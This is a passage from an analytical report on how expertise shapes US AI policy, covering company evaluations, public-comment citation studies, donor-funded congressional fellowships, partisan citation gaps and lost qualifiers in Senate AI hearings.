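Safety research may be an especially effective way for companies to set the agenda, because officials want it and companies do much of it. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Yew and Judge argue that such research can steer oversight away from binding law and towards standards that companies write for themselves. They compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a wildfire of fuel.

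Proponents' clearest example is evaluations, tests that measure what a model can do and how dangerous it might be. In their safety policies, Anthropic calls evaluations "strong evidence" of a model's abilities, and OpenAI says its tests reliably indicate when a model has crossed a danger threshold. Both companies use such tests to decide which safeguards to apply. But when California was considering SB 1047 in 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the "nascency" of the science as a reason not to legislate too prescriptively too early. OpenAI had told the US government in 2023 that evaluation practices were "nascent" and that public effort should go into maturing them.

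Together, the companies' statements imply that the tests are good enough for self-regulation but not for law, though there are innocent explanations for this. The policy documents that Yew and Judge quote date from 2025, so the science may have improved after the letters were written. A company can also replace a bad test in a week, while a legislature might take years. Amodei's warning applies well to the invented case of Model K, in which a drafter turned an immature test into a legal definition.

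Technical claims usually lose their qualifiers before they reach lawmakers. In this case the companies made sure the qualifier stayed in, because doubt about the tests gave them an argument for waiting. Even an accurate statement of uncertainty can be selective if a company gives it to lawmakers but omits it when describing its own safeguards.

Yew and Judge make a similar argument about open-source models, which developers release for others to download and modify. In 2021 Google urged the European Union to exempt open-source software from its AI law because such software was critical to innovation. The final law exempts much of it, though not high-risk systems. This proves little by Carpenter's standard, since academics and small developers who rely on free software also stood to gain. Yew and Judge argue that officials who judge a safety technique only by its stated purpose may miss its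 effect on the law. They don't claim that such techniques fail or that companies promote them in bad faith.

### What the public comments contain

If companies were controlling policy by flooding officials with technical material, written comments to federal agencies should show it. To check, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, searched the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and selected 40 dockets (public files on a proposed rule or a request for information) from ten agencies. Each docket mentioned AI or a related term, such as "large language model", and had led to a government response, such as a report or guidance.

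The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. Tran and colleagues removed supplementary attachments, copies from mass campaigns, and comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals. That left 2,664 comments, of which businesses had written 709, more than any other group.

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the citations, using separate instructions for links, footnotes and reference lists. In a check against comments the researchers had marked up by hand, it found 81 to 90 percent of the citations, depending on the type, and about four in five of its extractions were correct. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Their statistical model compared comments of equal length and allowed for differences between dockets and for organisations that had commented more than once.

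| Author of the comment | Sources in a comment of typical length | Sources compared with business | Research articles compared with business |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 9.6 | 2.4 times | about 8 times |
| Civil society group | 9.3 | 2.3 times | over 3 times |
| Government body | 8.6 | 2.2 times | over 5 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 6.7 | 1.7 times | about the same |
| Business | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
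| Individual | 2.5 | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

Each figure in the first column is the study's estimate for a business comment, about four sources, multiplied by that group's ratio. The differences among universities, civil society, government and trade associations could be due to chance, but all four clearly cited more sources than businesses did.

The totals make it unlikely that companies supplied a flood of research simply by writing more, which a comparison at equal length could miss. In the study's count, civil society groups cited 1,302 research works and universities 1,146, against 748 for businesses and 443 for trade associations. Businesses cited mostly websites. Some of those may be technical reports that AI companies publish on their own sites, so the study could understate how much technical material businesses cite, though not how many sources they cite overall.

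Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate businesses did, and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies submit informal comments and their associations argue in the terms agencies use.

Agencies reading these comments were often getting research that had not yet been peer reviewed. Preprints, which researchers post before peer review, made up 41.9 percent of the citations to research articles. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 401 later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The share of preprints didn't differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers accounted for comment length and repeat commenters.

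Just over half of the 779 commenters in that analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of them, the top 5 percent, made 54.8 percent of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Of businesses' citations to research, 15.6 percent were to their own work, compared with 40.3 percent for universities. These figures contradict Tran and colleagues' statement in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64 percent of it was in preprints, compared with 39 percent for universities.

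### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Tran and colleagues interpret these patterns with a typology from *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. An issue advocate uses evidence to narrow the choices to a preferred policy. An honest broker uses evidence to widen the choices or keep several open. A science arbiter answers factual questions and leaves the choice to others. Tran and colleagues classify businesses as issue advocates and civil society groups as honest brokers, and find universities and government bodies closest to science arbiters.

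Citation counts are weak evidence for those labels. An advocacy group could cite 50 studies from four kinds of source, all in favour of banning facial recognition, and it would be an issue advocate by Pielke's definition. A company could cite nothing and still set out three workable options. Tran and colleagues acknowledge they did not record which policies a comment endorsed or why it cited a source. They also suggest the roles may belong to particular organisations more than to sectors, which fits the self-citation figures better. A think tank with industry funding would presumably count as civil society here, so the categories may also hide some corporate influence.

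### Where the written record stops

Tran and colleagues have good evidence against one version of the critics' view. In these dockets, companies didn't overload agencies with research, and other groups supplied more of it. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed hardly mentioned overload either.

The result may not hold for future AI rules. Many of the 40 dockets were requests for information, which create no binding rule to challenge in court. In Wagner's account, companies pile up material partly to prepare for a lawsuit, so they would have a much stronger incentive to do so once an agency proposed rules with penalties.

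Companies could also have a different kind of control even with a low citation count. A company that knows how its own model behaves doesn't need to cite anyone, and an agency can't look up a source it hasn't been given. This is the uncertainty absorption that March and Simon described. Outsiders can check a university's claim by reading the paper it cites, but they may have no way to check a company's statement that a proposed test would be unworkable on its systems.

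Comments also arrive late, so a study of comments alone can miss earlier contacts with an agency. *Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) examined how the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on toxic air pollution for more than 100 industries. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, the agency had an average of 178 contacts per rule before it published a proposal, more than twice the number of comments it received afterwards. Industry's contacts in that period outnumbered those of public interest groups by more than a hundred to one.

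The gap is wider for Congress, because the comments Tran and colleagues studied went to agencies, not lawmakers. Some of the evidence may reach a bill through agency lawyers who advise on drafting. But Congress has no equivalent of a docket for briefings in members' offices or for the bill text that lobbyists bring. Tran and colleagues note that industry has a large advantage in lobbying and congressional testimony. To apply Carpenter and Moss's test to an AI bill, a researcher would need to know what a company told a member's office, what it left out and how the text changed afterwards. Lobbying disclosures list clients, pay and issues, but not the technical claims that lobbyists made.

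## The view that funders and parties choose which experts are heard

Some critics argue that when a lawmaker who distrusts a company's briefing turns to an independent expert, someone else has already chosen that expert. A donor decided which think tank could afford to hire, a fellowship program picked which technologist to train, or a committee's majority decided whom to call. Even if every expert speaks honestly, the lawmaker will still hear a narrow range of views. Some of these critics blame donors, and others blame the political parties.

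### The fellows in Senate offices

The argument about donors became public in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that trains experts in AI and biotechnology, then pays their salaries for a year or two while they work in congressional offices, federal agencies or think tanks. A 1970 law on government personnel allows this arrangement. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, effectively created the programme in 2022 with nearly $3 million.

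The three senators then leading on AI for the Senate majority leader each had a Horizon fellow, though one of the fellows worked mainly on biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license developers of advanced AI, also had a Horizon fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI.

Some critics objected to the subjects the fellows might favour. Open Philanthropy has long worried that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the fellows it funded would draw Congress's attention away from present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress focuses on a technology only briefly, so the subject chosen may be the only one it legislates on.

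Others objected to the source of the money. Moskovitz had joined an early investment round in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million. Raji argued that a licensing law would protect both companies from smaller rivals. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said that fellows should not draft bills on matters in which their funder has an interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure. He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that looked independent.

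Two months later, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) described a programme with more direct industry backing. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has placed scientists in government for fifty years, had put six AI fellows in Senate offices. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, proposed the idea and said he had acted on his own initiative.

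### How the programmes answer

The programmes reply that donors don't direct the fellows. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that fellows and host offices choose each other and agree on the work together. Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from anyone who seems to want a particular policy outcome. AAAS likewise told Bordelon that the companies had no say in choosing or placing fellows. Open Philanthropy's spokesman rejected Raji's economic argument, saying that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare start-ups. Moskovitz pledged to put any returns from Anthropic into philanthropy.

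These rules do more to stop donors from giving orders than to stop them from shaping the pool of people. An Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It added that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Horizon's later page left out the statement about shared interest, and both organisations told Politico that they do not screen for beliefs. Even so, a fellowship with a well-known funder will probably attract people who share the funder's concerns.

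Some evidence suggests a wider range of views. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* linked Horizon to effective altruism, a movement that applies data to charity and includes many people who fear catastrophe from AI. But the newspaper also reported that some fellows had published essays disputing those fears and opposing heavy regulation. Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats.

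The Examiner's main example shows how hard it is to prove a fellow's influence. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour limits on chip exports to China, but so do many Republicans who worry about the Chinese military, and Banks might have wanted a fellow because he already cared about the subject. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

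The programmes' other defence is that Congress has few alternatives. As a House aide, Travis Moore had to work out his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill. He told Bordelon that nobody in Congress could answer his technical questions, so he asked a big technology company, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, which has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016. Moore argues that people who understand technology are harder for lobbyists to mislead.

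TechCongress has the strictest rules of these programmes. It started with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by late 2023 it had gone two years without corporate funding and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Moore regards an applicant who wants to work only on AI as a "red flag". According to TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 30 of the 130 fellows it has placed became full-time congressional staff, and five more were about to.

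Few fellows stay on, which even supporters admit is a weakness. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Bordelon that most technology fellows leave within a year or two, so Congress doesn't build up knowledge of its own. Zwetsloot also says fellowships alone are not a long-term solution. Both would prefer that Congress employ permanent experts.

### Training the staff who are already there

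The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) trains people who already have policy jobs, selecting them partly by political outlook. Its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* offered 20 places for eight weeks in the summer of 2026. The next round, renamed the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*, includes weekly sessions, a weekend retreat, a policy memo written with a mentor and a $1,500 stipend. Applicants need no technical background. Fellows who work for the government must check for themselves whether ethics rules let them take the stipend.

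In 2023 Zach Graves, then FAI's executive director, was among the critics of corporate money. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had two technology fellows "presented" by Google and Facebook, and Graves called the company logos very problematic. FAI now lists Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Facebook's, Meta, among its corporate supporters. A stipend for a few weeks of evening classes gives a donor less influence over a staffer than a salary does, but a course can still shape which questions the staffer thinks to ask.

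| Programme | What it does | Where the money comes from | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Trains and pays experts placed in Congress, agencies and think tanks | Open Philanthropy at first, later also foundations and donor-advised funds | Refuses donors who seek specific policies |
| TechCongress | Places technologists in Congress | Foundations; no corporate money in the two years to late 2023 | Avoids applicants who want to work on only one technology |
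| AAAS AI fellows, 2023 | Placed six experts in Senate offices | About 35 percent from five AI companies | Companies had no role in selection or placement |
| FAI | Trains conservatives who keep their existing jobs | Foundations, companies and individuals who support the think tank | Refuses gifts linked to countries the US classes as adversaries |

The dispute has not slowed the programmes. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has had more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned 35 more in 2026, its largest group so far, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate* (early 2026). By July it was recruiting for 2027 (Binghamton University, *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*, 2026). Companies also reach staff without fellowships. In 2026 a technology industry non-profit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet executives (Shaw, *Staffers Drafting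 Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, 2026).

The loudest critics in 2023 were researchers who wanted more attention to present harms and thought the network would help the big AI companies. By November 2025 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was arguing that donors had manufactured public distrust of the technology. Fortune (2025) reported that he relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz. In September 2026, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) extended the charge to groups backed by allies of Anthropic. Both sets of critics think a small circle of donors has too much influence, but they disagree about whether the resulting laws would help or hurt the industry.

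### Who pays the think tanks

Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks were much larger than its first grant for fellows. Politico reported that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million the next month for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend both grants. In September 2023 he became a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic's public mission. RAND said its rules stop funders from influencing its analysis and described Matheny as financially disinterested.

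An idea can pass from a think tank to Congress with little on the public record. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He called it "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was unfinished and that the grants had no bearing on its recommendations. A member of Congress who later heard the idea in a briefing might not have known who wrote the plan.

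FAI's funders are more mixed. The foundation's *About* page lists Coefficient Giving and Stand Together Trust, part of the network around the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its corporate supporters and event sponsors have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the venture capital firm a16z. These companies disagree with one another about regulation, which complicates any claim that a think tank simply repeats its funders' views. FAI also says that its staff may disagree in public. But the page gives no amounts, so a reader can't tell how much FAI depends on any one supporter.

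American law requires less than this. A charity must file an annual tax return that anyone can read, but it may remove its donors' names from the public copy. Private foundations must list the grants they make, so outsiders can use those filings to work out part of a think tank's income. They can't trace money from donor-advised funds this way, because the donor gives to a sponsoring charity and later recommends where the money should go, and the public filing names only the sponsor.

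Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists 2024 grants to Horizon of $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both sponsor donor-advised funds, and the filings don't reveal who the original donors were or how many there were. The money may be benign, but Horizon's promise to refuse donors who want particular policies depends on its own judgement of donors the public can't identify.

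Some institutions disclose more than they have to. According to its *Donor guidelines*, Brookings has published a list of donors since 1983 and refuses anonymity to companies and governments. Foundations and individuals can ask for anonymity case by case, though Brookings discourages this. Others have set up a second organisation. FAI's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) announced FAI Action, which can lobby more freely than a charity and can legally withhold its donors' names from the public.

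This funding may grow. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient Giving's next wave of funding depends on two AI companies going public. This makes the conflict-of-interest argument stronger than it was in 2023, because the funder could give more if the companies its grantees want Congress to regulate rose in value. It doesn't show which way the conflict would bias the funder, since strict rules might well lower that value.

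### Committees that read different papers

Parties' choices of experts are much easier to measure, because committees and think tanks publish their citations. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, collected 49,345 congressional committee reports and hearing documents, starting in 1995 for reports and 2001 for hearings, along with 191,118 publications from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideological leaning. They matched the 424,199 scientific references in these documents to a database of scientific publications.

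Both parties cited more science over time, but documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Publications from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as those from right-leaning ones. The two sides also cited mostly different papers, with only 5 to 6 percent cited by both.

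That last figure is easy to misread because policy documents cite most papers only once, and a paper cited once can't be cited by both parties. Suppose documents cite 100 papers, 80 of them once and 20 of them twice. If each citation were equally likely to come from either party, both parties would cite only about 10 percent of the papers, even though party made no difference.

Furnas and colleagues calculated this baseline from the real data by shuffling the party labels at random while keeping the number of citations for each paper and each party the same. The shuffled data gave an overlap of 12 to 13 percent, so the two sides shared less than half as many papers as chance would produce. A stricter test used only papers with at least two citations.

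| Papers with two or more policy citations | Cited by both sides | Expected if party made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | 31.1 percent | 58.7 percent |
| Ideological think tanks | 20.5 percent | 50.6 percent |

The parties share about half as much evidence as they would if party played no role. In Congress, this gap closed only for papers cited at least 14 times in committee documents, about one paper in a thousand, and among think tanks it never closed.

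Democrats and Republicans may be less likely to cite the same research on AI than on other subjects. In *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that both parties cited the same economics papers at roughly half the expected rate, and the same computer science papers at only 20 to 25 percent of it. Papers that both parties cite also tend to be older and more prominent, and are less likely to be preprints. Much AI research is new, and Tran and colleagues found that commenters on AI policy often cite preprints. But the congressional data end in January 2021, before most AI bills, so the computer science in them may have little to do with current disputes.

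### Why the two sides might differ

Differences in subject matter don't seem to explain why the parties cite different research. The parties do work on different subjects. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, for example, cited more research on abortion and e-cigarettes under Democrats, and more on insurance costs and opioids under Republicans. To allow for this, Furnas and colleagues paired documents with nearly identical titles, and the shortfall in shared papers was about as large as before. Documents from the same side also cited more similar research than documents from opposite sides.

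One pair concerned the minimum wage. The left-of-centre Urban Institute mostly cited research on how a higher minimum wage changes the distribution of income, and the right-of-centre Employment Policies Institute almost entirely cited research on lost jobs. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents. Even if every paper was sound, a legislator who read only one document would not have known about the research on the other effect.

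A second possibility is that American scientists, who are mostly Democrats, study questions that interest Democrats, leaving Republicans with fewer useful papers to cite. Furnas and colleagues could not rule this out. It would explain why Republicans cite less science better than why the two sides cite so few of the same papers, because the shuffled baseline already allows for one side citing less. It could still explain some of the missing overlap if whole areas of research are useful to only one side.

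The remaining explanation is biased selection, in which each side looks for research that supports what it already wants. The minimum wage pair fits this explanation, and so do the attitudes of the people involved. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 staffers, officials, lobbyists, journalists and others in politics. Among the Democrats, 96.0 percent at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 63.7 percent of the Republicans. In the same survey, 40.7 percent of the Democrats and 8.2 percent of the Republicans called AAAS, the body behind the 2023 AI fellows, very trustworthy on public policy. A Republican office might therefore prefer an adviser from a conservative programme for reasons unrelated to technical skill.

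The citations don't show why anyone used a paper. A committee may cite a study because it changed members' minds or to justify a decision they had already made. The think-tank sample left out centrist and non-partisan institutions, which probably widened the gap. Hearing documents consist largely of testimony, so many of the citations are the witnesses' own. The data count them all under the party in control, even when the minority invited the witness, which should make the parties look more alike. Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans made up for citing less science by relying more on witnesses from outside universities and research bodies, though they call this analysis preliminary.

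The study's own funders include the Sloan and Peterson foundations, as well as Tides Advocacy and Data for Progress, which support progressive causes. A sceptical Republican might discount the results for that reason, but the data and code are public, so the sceptic can rerun the analysis.

### When the funder or the majority changes

Funders and parties could both narrow what lawmakers hear, but their effects should differ. If funders matter more, fellows with the same funder should raise similar concerns in Republican and Democratic offices, and advice should shift when the funder changes. If parties matter more, advice should shift when control of a committee changes, even if the funders stay the same.

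The best existing test of this view looks at party control. Furnas and colleagues followed 80 committees through 13 Congresses. When a committee passed from Republican to Democratic control, its documents gained an average of 196 scientific citations in the next Congress, and no similar jump appeared in the Congresses before the switch. The donors behind American think tanks presumably didn't all change at once, so they probably don't explain the increase. However, a new majority also brings a new agenda, which could explain it, and the study measured how much science the committees cited rather than whether its conclusions changed.

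Nobody has tested donors' influence as carefully. Politico's 2024 article *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Koch and others to counter fears about advanced AI. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that such systems "freaked" him out, was by then unconvinced that Congress had to crack down on them. His change of view could reflect advice backed by new funders, but he could also have learned more over the year. A researcher might get a cleaner comparison from TechCongress, which gave up corporate money around 2021, by checking whether its fellows worked on different bills before and after.

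A better opportunity to tell the influence of parties from that of funders comes in January 2027, when Democrats take over the majority, as Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, found no House member who directly employed a staffer working only on AI. Members' offices get most of their technical knowledge from committee staff, most of whom the majority hires. Fellowships will meanwhile place fellows in both parties' offices. If a committee's witnesses and citations change while its fellows come from the same programmes as before, party probably has more influence than funders over which experts are heard.

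The comparison will be harder if stock market listings by AI companies release new philanthropic money in the same months. Offices where the member stays the same would then be useful as a control. One example is the office of Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, who is hiring his own AI fellow for the new Congress and will choose that adviser whichever party runs the committees.

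## What happens to technical claims in hearings

The choice of witnesses matters partly because a hearing is one of the few places where an outsider can watch a technical claim pass from an expert to a lawmaker. Briefings and staff memos usually stay private. When a member repeats a witness's claim or builds a question on it, the official transcript records both versions, so a reader can check whether the member kept the witness's qualifiers.

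### How witnesses get their seats

A committee's majority invites most of the witnesses, and the minority calls one or more of its own. Members often know roughly what they will hear. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the first of his "Oversight of AI" hearings by telling Sam Altman of OpenAI that he had wanted him there because he had been constructive about AI's pitfalls as well as its promise. Blumenthal later thanked Altman and IBM for meeting privately with senators. The official hearing record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), contains both remarks.

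The largest study of who testifies, *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. The mix of witnesses varied over time and between committees, which the study relates to what a committee wants from a hearing, its relations with the executive branch, and how much expertise Congress has of its own. Mclaren's summary for the American Political Science Association, *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, identifies partisan incentives as the most important influence. In their book, Ban and colleagues add that close competition for control of government gives party leaders and interest groups opportunities to control what committees learn.

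Officials and think-tank witnesses tend to give the most analytical testimony, so a committee that replaces an analyst with a chief executive will probably hear fewer claims that anyone could check. A committee working out policy details has reason to want the analyst, while one trying to draw attention to an issue may prefer the executive. The data cover what witnesses said, though, not what members took from it.

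For AI, the closest study is Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyses all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, about 15 hours of recordings. Her totals are inconsistent, because she counts 21 witnesses when describing her method but later writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. Her appendix, which lists every witness, gives these numbers.

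| Leach's label for the witness | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry | 8 | Altman; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Brad Smith of Microsoft |
| Former or part-time technology industry | 5 | Gary Marcus, an AI scientist who has founded companies; Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley |
| News and broadcasting | 3 | Roger Lynch of Condé Nast |
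| State government | 1 | David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Industry's share is therefore 38 percent on a narrow count and 62 percent on a wide one. The wide count, however, puts Altman in the same group as Toner and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, who testified at a hearing held to get insiders' views of the companies. Leach's statement that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is too strong for either count.

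The panels were also small, with three or four witnesses each, compared with an average of about ten in the data Ban and colleagues collected. On a three-person panel, replacing one witness changes a third of the testimony. By May 2025 Republicans controlled the Senate, and the Commerce Committee called Altman, Smith and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Transcript* that all four urged a hands-off approach. Altman had asked for licensing two years earlier, so his position had changed as well as the panel's membership.

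### What the record holds besides the talking

A witness normally submits a written statement, reads a shorter version, and then takes questions from members in timed turns, which lasted seven minutes in May 2023. Afterwards members can send "questions for the record", which the witness answers in writing. The chair can also accept letters and reports from people who weren't invited to testify.

The spoken part of the May 2023 hearing takes up the first 56 pages of the printed record, less than 4 percent of the volume. Altman's spoken statement fills less than two pages and his written one fills 13. The written questions and answers, with an attachment from Altman, fill nearly 90 more. Outside submissions run past page 1,480, mostly because one advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, submitted a report of more than 1,250 pages.

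A qualifier dropped from the spoken exchange may remain in the written record, where few people will look for it. The written version can also differ in emphasis. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) attributed "tremendous possibilities" to AI that is safe and beneficial. Aloud, he said that AI could improve nearly every aspect of life and then added that it created serious risks.

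Some answers never reach the record. Senator Jon Ossoff asked Altman which abilities should bring a model under a licensing law. Altman wanted to send the office something more thoughtful, but Ossoff asked him to "opine" anyway. He named two, the ability to manipulate people's beliefs and the ability to help create new biological agents, and finished with "Things like that." That improvised answer is in the transcript, while a more considered one sent to a single senator's office would not automatically be added.

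### Three ideas that senators and witnesses shared

Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, then grouped passages of testimony, most of them about three lines long, into themes. She was looking for shared understandings of AI, especially ones that made some policies look natural and others unthinkable. She found three:

- AI will bring tremendous benefits, most of them in the future.
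- AI is inevitable, so laws to slow it down would be futile.
- American companies are building AI that carries American values, so regulation should be light enough to keep them ahead of China. Leach calls this AI nationalism.

She argues that industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators took them up, often without the uncertainty in the original testimony. If she is right, this is the "uncertainty absorption" that March and Simon described, but happening in public. The third idea has since moved from testimony into the titles of hearings. The Senate Commerce Committee held *Winning the AI Race* in May 2025, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* the next month. The second title made the need for U.S. leadership in AI a premise of the hearing before any witness testified.

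### Curing cancer, from a prospect to a use

In Leach's best example of a lost qualifier, Altman said on May 16, 2023, that OpenAI was working on tools that "one day" could help with problems such as climate change and curing cancer. He then said, "Our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things." At the second hearing, on July 25, Blumenthal said there "are enormously productive uses" of AI and listed curing cancer, treating diseases, screening X-rays and developing technology to help stop climate change.

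Leach is right about the wording. Altman was describing a prospect, while Blumenthal was describing a set of uses. The same list includes X-ray screening, which AI could already do, and a cure for cancer, which it could not deliver. A listener would have had no way to tell which of the two was already possible.

The July volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), read with the May volume, shows a more complicated sequence than Blumenthal getting the claim from Altman and then dropping the limit.

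| When | Speaker | What he said about curing disease | The limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, before any testimony | Blumenthal | The "promises of curing cancer" are encouraging | Kept, as a promise |
| May 16, testimony | Altman | Tools may help "one day"; current ones can't | Stated in full |
| July 25, opening statement | Blumenthal | There is "potential for benefits in curing diseases" | Kept, as potential |
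| July 25, later in the hearing | Blumenthal | Curing cancer is among AI's "productive uses" | Lost |

Blumenthal's list already included cancer before Altman spoke publicly. He could have picked it up in their private meeting, from Altman's written statement or from a newspaper. He also kept the limit on the claim in both opening statements and dropped it only later, in what sounds like an unscripted aside. The most likely explanation is that people are less careful when they speak without a script. This is a less striking finding than industry influence, but it would affect many more claims.

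It is also unclear whether the slip changed Blumenthal's views on policy. Leach worries that promised benefits draw attention away from present harms, but Blumenthal began both hearings with long lists of harms and was arguing for a licensing regime.

Some of Leach's other examples are weaker because her quotations stop early. She cites Senator Dick Durbin's list of AI's possible benefits, but he too spoke before the witnesses did, he said drug companies "could" use AI, and he then said the danger was profound as well. She quotes Senator Cory Booker saying he was excited about the future, but in his next sentence he said that what really concerned him was the destructiveness of recent technologies.

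Booker also said that there was no way to put the AI genie back in the bottle. Leach pairs this with the same metaphor from William Dally, an Nvidia executive, who used it four months later, in September 2023. She leaves out Marcus's reply to Booker that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles" and that some of them could still be kept in.

Leach studied one subcommittee under one chair and started from the position that the industry exaggerates what AI can do. She worked alone, and no second reader checked how she sorted the passages. She collected cases where a senator dropped a qualifier but did not count cases where a senator kept one, so her study can show that senators drop qualifiers but not how often.

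### How a question changes an answer

The same transcripts contain clearer losses, several of them from the way members ask questions. Senator Lindsey Graham asked Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, whether she agreed that a new agency should oversee AI. She replied that she "would have some nuances" and that Congress should build on the regulators it already had. Graham interrupted her repeatedly and concluded, "So, IBM says we don't need an agency."

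Senator Chris Coons let Montgomery answer more fully. She told him that she didn't want creating an agency to delay action on present risks, and she agreed that existing regulators were short of resources and powers. When Senator Cory Booker asked whether she could see a need for a nimble monitoring agency, she answered "Oh, absolutely." Near the end, Senator Peter Welch still counted only two of the three witnesses as in favour of a new agency. A staffer could accurately quote Montgomery either for or against one.

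Altman's call for licensing also changed during the hearing. In his opening statement he suggested licences for models "above a threshold of capabilities". Graham asked whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed, and Altman said yes. Then Senator Mazie Hirono, who couldn't picture a licensing scheme for something so vast, pointed out that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without one. Altman agreed and restored the threshold. He said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Later, Welch said that nobody should build an AI system without a licence, just as nobody builds a nuclear reactor without one. Altman called it "a great analogy" and didn't mention the threshold.

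Blumenthal reframed one of Altman's claims. He read out an old statement of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind. Altman answered about jobs. Marcus objected that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not told the senators what was. When Blumenthal pressed him, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which is much vaguer than the statement Blumenthal had read. But the correction seems to have lasted, since in July Blumenthal spoke of human extinction and job losses as separate dangers.

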